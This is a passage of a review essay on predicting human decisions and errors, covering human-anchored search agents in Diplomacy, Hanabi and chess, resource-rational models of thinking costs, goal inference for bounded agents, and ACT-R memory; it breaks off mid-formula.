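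The team measured prediction on 226 human games. They measured strength by playing one copy of the agent against six copies of the imitation policy, where an equally strong player would average 14.3% of the score. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the agent predicted people's orders about as well as imitation alone and scored 21.1%. With $\lambda = 0.001$, it scored 52.7% and was about 6% more accurate than the same search with no anchor penalty, which scored 46.5%. DORA, an agent trained by playing against itself without human games, matched only 29.1% of people's orders.

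Search therefore improved play in Diplomacy without improving prediction over imitation. One possible reason is that it looked only a single turn ahead.

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) replaced the single $\lambda$ with a range of values. In its algorithm, DiL-piKL, each simulated player draws a new $\lambda$ in every round. The higher the draw, the more closely the player follows human habits rather than playing for value. A mixture of such players leaves more probability on unusual actions than any single $\lambda$ does. The agent plays with a low $\lambda$ but models the others with higher ones, so it looks for the best reply to players who make human mistakes.

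Bakhtin's team trained an agent called Diplodocus this way and entered two versions in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one agent and six people, all anonymous. The two versions had the best average scores of the 48 participants who played more than two games, and an Elo rating model ranked them first and third. The tournament does not measure prediction on its own, because good play should help an agent win, as should a good model of the other players.

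Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and may give each other only limited hints. A partner who misreads human habits does badly however well it can calculate. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, built an agent for it in three steps, which they call piKL3:

1. They generate games by searching from an imitation policy with several values of $\lambda$, train a new network on those games, and repeat. The anchor is always the original human policy, so the games can't drift far from human conventions. The result is a model of players at several levels of skill.
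2. They train a partner for these modeled players by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for actions that people rarely take.
3. During play, the partner searches with a strong pull toward its own trained policy, mainly to avoid terrible moves in situations that its training did not cover.

The imitation policy averaged 19.7 out of 25 points when playing with itself. The improved model of people averaged from 21.8 with the strongest pull to 22.7 with the weakest. Hu's team reports that the finished agent did better than human experts when paired with a varied group of strangers. It also did better than a partner trained against plain imitation when experts played repeatedly with both. These results concern coordination, but Jacob's team had already found that anchored search predicted human actions in Hanabi at least as well as imitation did.

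### Searching for as long as a person would think

People think longer about some moves than others. In *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) built this into Allie, a model trained on 91 million Lichess blitz games. Allie predicts the next move, the result of the game and how many seconds the player will think. Its search runs a number of playouts proportional to the predicted thinking time, averaging 50 per move.

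Adding search of varying length raised Allie's accuracy at predicting human moves by only 0.2 percentage points, and a fixed 50 playouts per move did just as well. Varying-length search predicted moves better than no search only for players rated 2300 and above.

The difference was much larger when Allie played against people. Zhang's team ran 7,483 games on Lichess with 2,412 players and grouped the opponents by rating. For each group, they measured the gap between Allie's estimated rating in those games and the group's average rating. A gap of zero would mean that Allie played exactly at its opponents' level.

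| Version of Allie | Average gap (Elo) | Largest gap (Elo) | Allie's rating against 2500-rated players |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 127 | 351 | 2136 |
| Fixed search | 80 | 166 | 2318 |
| Search time follows predicted thinking time | 49 | 95 | 2528 |

The two versions with search match the same share of moves but differ by 210 points against the strongest opponents. One or two critical positions can decide a game while barely affecting move-matching accuracy, and people stop to think in those positions. Choosing the right moment to search therefore seems to help match how serious people's mistakes are overall, but there is much weaker evidence that it helps predict which mistakes they make. Several opponents also complained that Allie blundered late in games.

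### Elite players

*Matilda*, a single-author preprint, describes a system that adds engine search to Maia-3. An engine evaluates the 16 moves that Maia-3 rates most likely, and a small network then uses those evaluations to adjust Maia-3's probabilities. The network learns the size of these adjustments from human games rather than using a fixed formula.

In blitz games by players rated 3000 or more, accuracy rose from 60.1% to 66.1% and cross-entropy fell by 18.5%. The preprint also compares two smaller versions of the model trained on the same games, one with the engine's evaluations and one without, to isolate the effect of the engine. The evaluations reduced cross-entropy by 2.3% for players rated 2800 to 2900, 5.1% for 2900 to 3000, and 9.6% above 3000. The data for blitz players rated below 2800 had no engine evaluations, so the study does not test whether search helps predict their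 moves.

Engine use by the players could produce the same pattern. Programs and flagged cheaters made up at least three quarters of the raw data above a 3000 rating. The study removes them, but it can't remove cheaters Lichess hasn't caught. Results from Go make it less likely that engine use explains the whole effect. Search improved predictions of professionals' moves by 1.8% in games from 2014 and 2015, before strong Go engines existed, and by 2.2% in games from 2025. It made almost no difference for strong amateurs.

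The gains came from predicting good moves. Among players rated 2800 and above, the full system had 34.5% lower cross-entropy than Maia-3 when the player chose the engine's top move. When the player chose any other move, its predictions were 3.8% worse than Maia-3's. These other moves include every blunder, though not all of them are mistakes. Search mainly helped the system identify which errors a very strong player would avoid.

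### Better networks without search

Maia-3 predicts moves better without search than Allie does with it. Maia-3 has fewer parameters than Allie, so size alone doesn't explain its lead, though it is larger than any of the networks that Jacob's team searched with. It was also designed for chess. Search could still improve Maia-3's predictions, and *Matilda* found that search still adds a good deal when predicting elite players' moves.

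A network may learn much of what a short search would reveal. If players at some level usually see a two-move threat, a network trained on their games can learn to recognize positions that contain one without playing it out. Enlarging Maia-3 improved predictions most for strong players, as did adding search to Maia. This fits the idea that a bigger network and a search program provide some of the same information, but it doesn't show whether the network looks ahead within its own computation.

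Strong players choose good moves more often, so any reliable source of move values should help predict their moves, however they found them. This could explain why adding search improves predictions more for strong players, even if a predictor doesn't need to think ahead as they do. It could also explain the gains in slower games, because people play better moves when they have more time.

*Matilda* compares Stockfish and Leela, which search in very different ways. Replacing one with the other left the gains almost unchanged for players rated 2800 to 3000. Searching more deeply also barely changed the gains, although the deeper search preferred a different move in about a third of positions. If the gains came from imitating how the players themselves search, such large changes to the search should have affected the gains. The results fit the weak version of the thesis better, since the predictor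 gained from knowing which moves survive calculation, whichever program did the calculating.

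## Can mistakes be predicted from the cost of thinking?

A search program can identify good moves by calculation, but it can't show which calculations a weaker player will skip. Resource-rational analysis tries to predict this by estimating when thinking is worth the effort, on the assumption that people make the best use of limited time, memory and computation. This applies goal-based prediction to the choice of how to think. The agent is assumed to make that choice well, even if the resulting action is a mistake.

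### Choosing how to think

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, define the best mental strategy $h^*$ as

$$h^* = \arg\max_{h \in H}\; \Big( E[u(\text{result}) \mid h] - E[\text{cost} \mid h] \Big).$$

$H$ is the set of strategies the agent's mind can run, and $u$ is the value of the decision a strategy leads to. The cost covers the time and mental effort that the agent could have used for something else. The best strategy is often a heuristic, a simple rule such as taking the first option that is good enough.

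To apply the formula, a modeler describes the problem, lists the available mental operations and the time or effort each takes, and works out the best strategy. The modeler then compares this strategy with what people do and revises the assumptions if the two don't match.

For an agent that thinks in steps, the theory gives a rule for when to stop. Callaway, Lieder and colleagues, in *A resource-rational analysis of human planning*, define the value of a computation $c$, for an agent with beliefs $b$, as

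$$\text{VOC}(b,c) = Q(b,c) - Q(b,\text{stop}).$$

$Q(b,c)$ is the payoff the agent can expect if it performs computation $c$ and then continues as well as possible, minus all the costs of thinking. $Q(b,\text{stop})$ is the payoff it can expect if it acts now. The agent should stop thinking when no computation $c$ has a $Q(b,c)$ greater than $Q(b,\text{stop})$.

Suppose a chess player sees a piece that looks safe to capture. In nine out of ten positions like this, the capture is safe and gives a 0.80 chance of winning. In the tenth, it is a trap and gives a 0.40 chance. The best other move gives a 0.60 chance either way. The player can find out whether the capture is safe by checking the opponent's reply, but this uses time the player may need later.

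- A player who captures without checking has a winning chance of $0.9 \times 0.80 + 0.1 \times 0.40 = 0.76$.
- A player who checks, and captures only if it is safe, has a chance of $0.9 \times 0.80 + 0.1 \times 0.60 = 0.78$, before the cost of the time.

Checking therefore gains 0.02. If the player loses more than that from the time spent checking, the best strategy is to capture at once and fall into every trap of this kind. The theory predicts which blunder the player will make and when it should disappear. If one in four such captures were a trap, checking would gain 0.05, and a player who loses 0.03 from the time spent would start to check.

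Softmax choice could not explain why 40% of players made the tempting capture in the earlier invented position. This theory can, if 40% of the players value time at more than 0.02. But this counts as a prediction only if the modeler gets that 40% from something other than the moves.

The theory can also predict how often people make an error. Lieder and Griffiths describe a model by Vul and colleagues in which people decide by imagining possible outcomes. If acting takes no more than three times as long as imagining one outcome, it is best to imagine just one. Someone who does this would bet on an event with a 70% chance 70% of the time, and would be right 58% of the time, compared with 70% if they always bet on it. People often do bet in these proportions, and they move toward always choosing the likelier event as the stakes rise.

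### Anchoring

In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the number of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it showed. People then estimated the number of countries, and their estimates were biased toward the number on the wheel. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from such a number, called an anchor, and adjust too little.

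Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman (2012), in *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring*, argued that it can be optimal to stop adjusting a first guess early. In their model, the mind makes a series of small random adjustments to that guess. The guesses would eventually stop depending on the starting point, but they become reasonably accurate long before that.

A simplified version shows how the costs determine the error. Suppose each adjustment halves the remaining distance to the right answer, which is typically 16 minutes away, and each minute of error costs 10 points. The first adjustment saves 80 points, the second 40 and the third 20. If an adjustment costs 30 points, the best strategy is to make two and stop with a quarter of the distance left. People don't know how far away the right answer is, so they make two adjustments whatever the distance. They end up 4 minutes short when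 the answer is 16 minutes away and 8 minutes short when it is 32. If an adjustment costs only 15 points, they should make three and stop with an eighth of the distance left.

In *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2018) tested whether people adjust a starting estimate less when they are penalized for taking time and more when they are penalized for errors. Participants saw when a bus had left on ten earlier days, then predicted when a passenger who reached the stop at a given time would depart. They lost either nothing or 30 points per second, and either nothing or 10 points per unit of error. Each participant made predictions under all four combinations. In the first experiment, 24 people started from their own guesses. In the second, 43 people first said whether the passenger would leave before or after a suggested time.

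The table shows how much of the distance from the anchor to the actual departure time people covered.

| Costs | Own anchor | Suggested anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Neither time nor errors | 43.6% | 30.0% |
| Errors only | 57.8% | 44.4% |
| Time only | 19.6% | 24.5% |
| Both | 42.5% | 32.0% |

The costs changed the size of the adjustments in the predicted directions, but any theory in which people try harder when accuracy is rewarded would predict the same directions. With only two levels of each cost, the experiments also can't show whether people adjust gradually or switch between a fast and a slow way of thinking, as Lieder and colleagues acknowledge.

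People covered little more than half the distance even when time was free and errors were costly. The cost of time doesn't seem to explain this shortfall, but some of it isn't a mistake, because the departure times were partly random and even a perfect forecaster's predictions would vary less than the actual times. The suggested anchors did affect predictions, since the later one raised the average predicted delay from 10.0 to 12.1 minutes.

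### Recording what people inspect

Two people can choose the same action after thinking in different ways. Callaway and colleagues observed part of the thinking by hiding information and recording which pieces people clicked to reveal. In their first experiment, 51 people chose three-step routes through a map with 12 locations. Each location was worth −10, −5, 5 or 10 points, and people lost 1 point for each value they revealed.

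Before any clicks, every route has an expected value of zero. After one click, the player can take a route through the clicked location if its value is positive and avoid that location if not. The click therefore raises the expected score by $(5+10)/4 = 3.75$ points, well above the charge for clicking. Later clicks tend to be worth less because they are less likely to change which route the player takes. A player following the optimal strategy will therefore accept a worse route after many clicks than after a few, and people tended to do the same.

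The researchers compared the optimal strategy with standard search methods, adding softmax noise to each model's choice of clicks. The optimal strategy reduced cross-entropy by 11.5% relative to random clicking. The best standard method, which always explores the most promising route, reduced it by 8.3%. Both figures are low partly because many clicks were equally useful.

People scored about 70% as many points as the optimal strategy. Given what they had revealed, they chose the best route 98.6% of the time, so nearly all their bad routes came from what they had failed to inspect. When their clicking departed from the optimal strategy, they had stopped too early in 28.3% of cases, stopped too late in 6.3%, and clicked on the wrong location in the rest. They also preferred to inspect the first step of a route before the second, although the order made no difference to the optimal strategy.

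A second experiment, with 53 people, varied where the large rewards and losses were. In one version, the first step was worth at most 4 points and the last up to 48, so the optimal strategy was to inspect the end of the route first. People clicked an end location first 95.0% of the time, compared with 0.3% when the large values came at the start. The standard search methods did not predict that people would plan backwards.

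### Heuristics for risky choice

*Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* (Krueger, Callaway and colleagues, 2022) used the theory to find heuristics instead of starting with a list of known ones. Participants chose among six gambles whose payoffs depended on which of four outcomes occurred. They knew the probabilities but had to click to see each of the 24 payoffs. The researchers varied the stakes, the price of a click and how unequal the probabilities were, making 50 versions of the task. They used reinforcement learning to find a nearly optimal strategy for each version, and tested the results on 2,368 people.

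The computed strategies included two that psychologists already knew. One is to check only the most likely outcome of each gamble, and the other is to check almost everything. A newer heuristic is to check the most likely outcome of one gamble after another and stop at the first payoff that is high enough. This leads people to take gambles that pay well in the most likely case without seeing that they pay badly in the others. A fourth strategy is to start in a similar way, then check the second most likely outcome of the most promising gambles.

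People used all four strategies and mostly switched between them as the theory predicted. For example, when each click deducted more points, they relied more on the heuristic that stops at the first good payoff. But they earned only 57.1% as many points as the computed strategies. Krueger and colleagues divided the gap into four parts.

| Source of the lost points | Share of the gap |
|---|---|
| Using a worse strategy than the best one | 63.0% |
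| Possible hidden costs, such as the effort of clicking | 23.0% |
| Carrying out the right strategy badly | 7.2% |
| Not choosing the best gamble given what they had seen | 6.8% |

More than a third of the gap came from people choosing a gamble at random when they should have looked at some payoffs first. The computed strategies never did this, so the theory predicted many of the ways people simplify the task but not the mistake that contributed most to the gap.

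### How far ahead to plan

If planning takes effort, people should plan only as far ahead as a problem requires. Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues tested this in *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (2025), using a phone game in which players trace a path through a grid to collect every gem without visiting any point twice. Always going to the nearest gem solves some grids but leads to a dead end in others. The researchers built a planner that finds the shortest path to the next $n$ gems, follows it and plans again. They grouped 90 grids by the smallest $n$ that could solve them, from 1 to 8.

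For the 65 players who tried at least 80 grids, the researchers compared the number of gems each player collected before first turning back with the planner's results at each depth. In every group, the planner with the smallest sufficient depth was most often the best match. Across all the grids, planning to the smallest sufficient depth also matched players better than any fixed depth.

The evidence weakened when the researchers made the planner more realistic by adding occasional random steps. This improved the fit, but the adaptive planner then matched players no better than one that always planned eight gems ahead. The planner also needed more random steps to match players on grids that required deeper planning, and the theory does not predict which wrong steps players will take.

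### Can the costs explain any mistake?

A modeler who can freely choose the costs of thinking can make any mistake look optimal by assigning a low cost to the strategy that produces it and high costs to all the others. In a commentary published with Lieder and Griffiths' article, Bates, Sims and Jacobs object that the theory uses a different limit for each kind of task, such as time for decisions and storage for memory. They warn that this can lead to "just-so" explanations, and propose instead a single limit on how much information the mind can carry. This limit is closely related to the divergence penalty used in piKL.

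Lieder and Griffiths accept that careless assumptions about costs can produce bad models. They recommend measuring limits such as memory capacity separately, and testing a model on behavior it was not designed to explain. They also admit these measurements are difficult.

The clicking experiments partly avoid the problem because the researchers set the price of information themselves. They predicted that people would plan backwards based on a change in the rewards, without fitting the price to people's behavior. But this shows only that people respond sensibly to a stated price. It doesn't measure how much time and effort it takes a chess player to imagine the opponent's reply.

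### Who works out the best strategy?

Finding the best way to think about a task can be harder than the task itself. In the first route-planning experiment, each of the 12 locations is either hidden or shows one of four values, so there are $5^{12}$, or about 244 million, possible states of knowledge, although many are equivalent by symmetry. Callaway and colleagues computed the optimal strategy by working backwards from the end of the task, which no participant could have done. They note that their model assumes people can identify the best computation without effort.

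Lieder and Griffiths reply that people don't have to solve this problem themselves, because evolution and learning have already given them good heuristics. This is plausible for familiar decisions with real consequences. It is less plausible for situations that are new or rare, or where mistakes matter little, and people might make many mistakes in those situations.

Evolution and learning also can't select precisely between strategies that work almost equally well. In the route-planning task, 45% of people's clicking decisions were suboptimal, yet people achieved 86.8% of the highest possible value of computation. The theory may therefore predict how much people lose through poor thinking better than it predicts the particular errors they make.

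The person making the prediction has to calculate the best strategy, because they can't rely on evolution to find it. Krueger and colleagues needed a specially designed algorithm to do this for a task with only 24 hidden numbers, and chess would be far harder.

### Mistakes when thinking is cheap

People still make mistakes when information is free. When clicks cost nothing in the gambling task, the computed strategy usually looked at almost every payoff, but people often left many unseen. The effort of moving the mouse and making sense of the numbers may explain this. But even when Krueger and colleagues modeled that effort as a hidden cost, set to match the amount of information people gathered, it explained only 23% of the lost points.

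People also sometimes think too much. Lieder and Griffiths cite research on quick visual judgments, such as whether more dots are moving left or right, in which people gathered more evidence than was optimal. An extra cost of thinking would make people stop sooner, so it can't explain this error.

### Between the goal and the mechanism

*Rational Use of Cognitive Resources* (Griffiths, Lieder and Goodman, 2015) places the approach between describing the problem a mind solves and describing the steps it uses to solve it. Besides the agent's goal, a predictor needs to know which mental operations the agent can perform, how much time and effort they take, and what situations the agent is used to. The weak version of the thesis requires this kind of information.

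The predictor doesn't always have to repeat the agent's steps. In the simplified anchoring example, it can multiply the distance from the anchor by one quarter instead of working through each adjustment. Eluchans and colleagues likewise do not claim that people use their planning algorithm.

With some heuristics, though, the easiest way to predict the choice is to run the heuristic. If someone takes the first gamble whose most likely payoff is high enough, a predictor can find that gamble by checking the same payoffs in the same order.

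## Did the agent believe something false, or think too little?

Resource-rational analysis predicts mistakes from the time and effort that thinking takes, but a person can also think carefully and go wrong because of a false belief. People can also err by correctly following a faulty procedure. Either too little thought or a false belief can lead to the same wrong action, so the action alone may not be enough to predict what the person will do next.

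### A walk to a closed shop

A woman leaves work at 5:30 to eat at a noodle shop that closes at 6. She stops at the bank on the way, arrives at 6:10 and finds the shop closed. She may have believed it closed at 7, or she may have known the closing time but not added up how long the bank and the walk would take.

Both explanations predict the walk, but they disagree about what would have happened if someone had spoken to her before she left.

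| Before she leaves | She believes the shop closes at 7 | She knows it closes at 6 but hasn't added up the times |
|---|---|---|
| Someone tells her it closes at 6 | She changes her plan | She still goes |
| Someone gives her ten minutes to plan | She still goes | She changes her plan |

Suppose an observer thinks the two explanations are equally likely, and each correctly predicts her reaction to hearing the closing time 90% of the time. Watching her walk leaves the odds even. If she still goes after hearing the closing time, the odds become 9 to 1 that she had planned too little.

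Real tests are less conclusive, because hearing the closing time might prompt her to add up the times. Telling her that she will arrive too late would change her plan in either case, so it wouldn't help the observer tell the two cases apart.

### False beliefs and temptation

Several research groups have written programs that infer what an agent wants while allowing for its mistakes. Each program has a generative model, which describes how an agent's goals and limitations produce its actions. The program then uses Bayes' rule to find which goals and limitations best explain the observed actions.

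*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models an agent that can have false beliefs and give in to temptation. The agent assigns a probability to each way the world might be, updates these probabilities as it sees more, and chooses actions with a softmax over their expected values. It also multiplies a reward $d$ steps away by $1/(1+kd)$, where a larger $k$ means more impatience.

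This discounting can reverse the agent's preferences. With $k=1$ and delays in days, \$100 today is worth 100 and \$110 tomorrow is worth only 55. But \$100 in 30 days is worth 3.2 and \$110 in 31 days is worth 3.4, so the agent plans to wait for the larger sum, then changes its mind on day 30 and takes the \$100. A "naive" agent doesn't foresee this change, while a "sophisticated" one does and avoids the temptation.

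In one example, an agent takes a long route to a vegetarian cafe, passing a closed noodle shop. The agent may have been avoiding a donut store on the shorter route, or it may have wanted noodles and not known that the shop was closed. The route suggests that the agent likes noodles if it was confident that the shop was open, but gives no information about how much it likes them if it knew the shop was closed.

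Evans and colleagues asked 71 people to explain either this route or one where the agent headed toward the cafe but stopped for donuts. For both routes, the model's three highest-rated explanations were also the three people gave most often.

Another 50 people saw an agent choose the donut store twice and the cafe once. The model gave a 59% probability that the agent preferred the cafe, and 54% of the people thought so too. The margin of error was 7 points, so people may have been evenly split. Still, many did not assume the agent preferred what it chose most often.

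### Plans that stop too early

The agent in that model can be wrong about the world, but it has no limit on how far ahead it plans. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, built an agent that knows its surroundings but searches only a limited distance before acting:

1. The agent draws a random budget, which is the number of states it will examine.
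2. It searches for a route to its goal. It examines state $s$ with probability proportional to $e^{-f(s)/\gamma}$, where $f(s)$ is the cost of reaching $s$ plus a rough estimate of the remaining distance, and $\gamma$ sets the randomness.
3. When it reaches the goal or uses up the budget, it stops searching and follows the route to the last state it examined.
4. It searches again when that route ends or something unexpected happens.

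One test of the model used a maze with three gems, some behind locked doors. Each key can be used only once. An agent that doesn't plan far enough ahead may use its only key on the first of two doors and get stuck.

The observer's program infers the agent's goal by keeping many hypotheses, each with a goal and a partial plan. It extends the plans by running the agent's search procedure and drops hypotheses that don't fit what the agent does. The program therefore simulates the agent's reasoning, which any accurate predictor must do if the strong version of the thesis is true. But the researchers designed it that way, so its success doesn't show that simulation is necessary.

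In a pilot study, eight people watched ten paths and judged which gem the agent wanted. The program's judgments correlated with theirs at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for a model using softmax choice. Five other people produced paths themselves. Three quarters of the way through each path, the program's top guess was the right gem 79% of the time. In a game where players stacked lettered blocks to spell one of five words, its top guess was the right word 73% of the time.

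*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) adds two more kinds of mistake. At each step, the agent may confuse its goal with a similar one, for example by spelling "paer" instead of "pear", or carry out an action it didn't intend. Someone who takes one step out of the house and goes back for the keys has probably made a slip, but someone who reaches the bus stop before turning back probably didn't plan ahead.

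Alanqary and colleagues found that the model's inferences correlated with people's judgments at 0.87 in the maze game (18 people) and 0.86 in the word game (27 people). In one maze, the agent opened the first door on the way to the red gem with a key it would need later. People realized at once that it wanted the red gem, though the agent could no longer get it. The softmax model's estimate shifted toward the yellow gem, which the agent could still reach. In the word game, "paer" shifted the softmax model's estimate toward "reap", because "reap" was fewer moves away than "pear".

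Softmax did well when agents quickly corrected their mistakes. In the word game, its inferences correlated highly with people's judgments even when the agent had planned badly, probably because the agent needed only one or two moves to undo the error. Modeling the planning helped more when the agent followed a bad plan for longer.

These correlations show that the models interpret mistakes much as people do, but they don't measure how well the models predict an agent's next mistake.

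### Estimating how much an agent thought

A search budget can also be used to predict actions. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, treat the amount of computation an agent does as a hidden quantity to estimate from its behavior. The probability that agent $i$ takes action $a$ in situation $s$ is

$$P_i(a \mid s) = \sum_\beta P_i(\beta)\,\pi(a \mid s, \beta),$$

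where $P_i(\beta)$ is the chance that the agent thinks for $\beta$ steps and $\pi(a \mid s, \beta)$ is the chance that it then chooses $a$. The method needs an algorithm that can stop at any step and give an answer. One long run then shows what the agent would do at every smaller budget too.

A budget model, unlike softmax choice, can account for how hard a mistake is to see. Suppose a chess player considers only his own move on 40% of turns, also considers the opponent's reply on 35%, and looks further on 25%. He will fall into a trap that the reply exposes 40% of the time. He will fall into one that takes another move to expose 75% of the time, even if it is no more damaging. Softmax predicts the same error rate for both traps if the moves in one position have the same values as the moves in the other.

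Jacob and colleagues first tested the method on simulated agents in mazes. It predicted 44% of their actions, compared with 20% for a softmax model. The agents planned the way the method assumes, so the test shows only that it works when its assumptions are right.

They then tested it on human chess players, using tree search guided by a small imitation network.

| Model | Move-matching accuracy |
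|---|---|
| Imitation network alone | 42.06% |
| Search with a fixed budget | 43.64% |
| Search with an estimated pull toward the imitation network, by player rating | 43.77% |
| Search with an estimated budget, by player rating | 44.17% |

The test set had about 12,000 moves, so each figure has a standard error of nearly half a point. Estimating the budget therefore gave at most a small advantage over estimating the pull. The estimated budgets were larger for stronger players and in slower games, as we would expect if they measure how much players think.

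In a third test, a speaker described one of three colors so that a listener could pick it out. The budget was the number of rounds of reasoning about how the other player would use or understand the words. Modeling the budget hardly improved predictions of the intended color over a model that took words literally (84.0% against 83.3%). But the estimated budgets again seemed meaningful, since they suggested that the weakest players used words literally while stronger players sometimes took the listener's view into account.

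An estimated budget can still be misleading, because the model doesn't allow for false beliefs. If a chess player has learned a wrong rule about an endgame, the model can explain the resulting blunders only as too little search or as habits copied from the imitation network. To compare all these explanations, a model would need to include both beliefs and budgets. *AutoToM* (2025) describes a program that proposes a model of the agent and adjusts it, so researchers don't have to choose one in advance.

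### Wanting and planning

Experiments can show whether an agent believed something false or planned too little, but they can't separate what it wants from how badly it plans. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this limit with a simple construction in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

A reward function $R$ specifies how much the agent values each action in each situation. A planner $p$ turns the reward function into a policy $\pi$, so $p(R)=\pi$. The planner includes all the agent's false beliefs, biases and limits. For any policy, we can build several pairs of planner and reward function that produce it exactly. The table shows such pairs for the woman who walked to the noodle shop.

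| Pair | What she wants | How she plans |
|---|---|---|
| $(p, R)$ | Noodles | Imperfectly |
| $(p_\pi, 0)$ | Nothing | She would act this way whatever she wanted |
| $(p_g, R_\pi)$ | To do exactly what she does | She always takes the action with the highest reward |
| $(-p_g, -R_\pi)$ | To avoid exactly what she does | She always takes the action with the lowest reward |
| $(-p, -R)$ | To avoid noodles | She acts as an imperfect planner with the opposite goal would |

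Here $R_\pi$ is 1 for the action she takes in each situation and 0 for every other action. All five pairs predict the same actions in every situation, including when someone tells her the closing time or gives her longer to plan. More observations therefore can't rule out any of them.

It may seem that the simplest explanation should win. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair, $K$, by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Given a program for any pair $(p,R)$, a few more lines can run the planner on the reward, get the policy $\pi$, and build the pair $(p_\pi,0)$. So

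$$K(p_\pi,0) \le K(p,R) + c,$$

where $c$ is the length of those extra lines. This is also true when $(p,R)$ is the simplest pair that fits, so the explanation in which she wants nothing is always close to the simplest one. Reversing the signs of $p$ and $R$ takes only a few more symbols, so simplicity can't tell us whether she wants noodles or wants to avoid them.

The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language that expresses the ordinary explanation in a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the ordinary explanation is considerably more complex than the strange ones, because it must specify how strong each bias is and when it applies.

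### Assumptions that help

People often agree about what others want, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues looked for assumptions that a program could use. One is that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. This isn't enough, because someone who pursues a goal perfectly still looks the same as someone who wants to avoid that outcome but always chooses the worst way to do so. The researchers therefore also assumed either that people plan fairly well or that the observer knows what they want in some of the tasks.

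With these assumptions, a neural network could learn how a simulated person plans. This sometimes worked better than assuming the wrong bias, but the network planned so inexactly that it lost more accuracy than it gained.

A rough description of an agent's mistakes can be enough to improve inferences about its rewards. *Human irrationality* found that an observer who knew only the type of bias, and not its exact strength, often inferred rewards better than one who assumed softmax choice. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that a tiny error in the model of the person can, in the worst case, cause a large error in the inferred reward. In its experiments, though, the inferred rewards became more accurate as the model improved.

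Knowing how the agent reaches its decisions can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice calling Bob's bet at poker with a very strong hand. She may want his money and expect to win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, because he seems confident, that he has the better hand. If we could see that her decision procedure calculates the odds from the cards and calls when she is likely to win, we would conclude that she wants the money. But we would still have to know what each part of the procedure represents, and that is much harder to work out for a brain than for a labeled program.

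### Does a predictor need to know?

To predict what an agent does, we don't need to separate its goals from its planning. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof assumes that the observer already knows the agent's whole policy and so can predict every action. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A model could predict his smoking very well without identifying what he values.

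But real predictors see only some of an agent's behavior. An observer who has only seen the woman walk to the closed shop needs some idea of why she went to predict what she will do when she learns the closing time. With enough records of how people respond to such news, though, a predictor could learn their responses directly.

Average accuracy can hide a failure to account for false beliefs. *From Belief Inference to Task Action* (2026) gave language models stories about agents with different beliefs, and asked for each agent's beliefs and the best plan given those beliefs. On 455 cases, Anthropic's Claude identified every agent's beliefs but gave the best plan only 68% of the time. In a related set of 485 cases, a model could have ignored the agents' beliefs, always chosen the plan that was best in the real world, and been right 96% of the time. It would have been wrong only in the 19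 cases where an agent's beliefs made a different plan look best.

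## What do step-by-step models of slips and lapses predict?

A person can want the right thing, have no false beliefs and have plenty of time to think, and still leave their card in a cash machine. Two groups of researchers try to predict errors like this in routine, skilled work. Psychologists simulate the mental steps in a task to see which one fails. Reliability engineers, who estimate the risk of accidents at places like nuclear plants, mostly use tables of how often people fail at a type of task under given conditions.

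### Slips, lapses and mistakes

In 1981, the psychologist Donald Norman separated slips from mistakes. Someone who makes a slip intends the right action but does something else, such as pouring orange juice into their coffee, whereas someone who makes a mistake carries out the wrong intention. In *Human Error* (1990), James Reason treated failures of memory, such as forgetting a step, as a separate category called lapses.

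Reason sorted errors by the engineer Jens Rasmussen's three levels of performance. At the skill-based level, people carry out practiced actions with little attention, and their errors are slips and lapses. At the rule-based level, they match the situation to a rule they know, such as closing a valve when a certain alarm sounds. They go wrong by using a good rule in the wrong situation or by following a bad rule. At the knowledge-based level, no rule fits, so they reason from an understanding that may be incomplete.

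Slips are often predictable because they follow habits. A man who drives to work every weekday may set out for the supermarket on Saturday and find himself on the road to his office. Someone who knows his habits could guess this error in advance. But Reason's levels don't give the probability that it will happen on a particular Saturday.

### How ACT-R forgets

A cognitive architecture is a program that models the parts of the mind that stay the same from task to task, such as memory. In ACT-R, developed by the psychologist John Anderson and colleagues, a modeler supplies facts, called chunks, and rules for using them. Many of the model's errors come from memory. *Activation of Chunks and Base-Level Learning* (2020), a set of tutorial notes, describes a model that learns which number goes with each prompt. The model behaves more like a person when ACT-R's activation mechanism is switched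 on. Without it, the model answers perfectly from the second trial on and never gets faster.

Activation measures how easily a chunk comes to mind. Brasoveanu (2015), in *Intro to the ACT-R subsymbolic level for declarative memory*, gives the activation of chunk $i$ as

$$A_i = B_i + \sum_j W_j S_{ji}, \qquad B_i = \ln \sum_k t_k^{-d}.$$

Here $t_k$ is the time in seconds since the $k$th use of the chunk, and $d$ is the rate of decay, usually 0.5. Frequent and recent use raises $B_i$. The other term adds activation from the current goal. Each element $j$ of the goal activates the chunks associated with it, and $S_{ji}$ is the strength of its association with chunk $i$. The weights $W_j$ add up to a fixed total, so when a goal has more elements, each one contributes less activation.

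ACT-R adds random noise to the activation, and the model recalls the chunk only if the total exceeds a threshold $\tau$. If $s$ is the amount of noise, the probability of recall is

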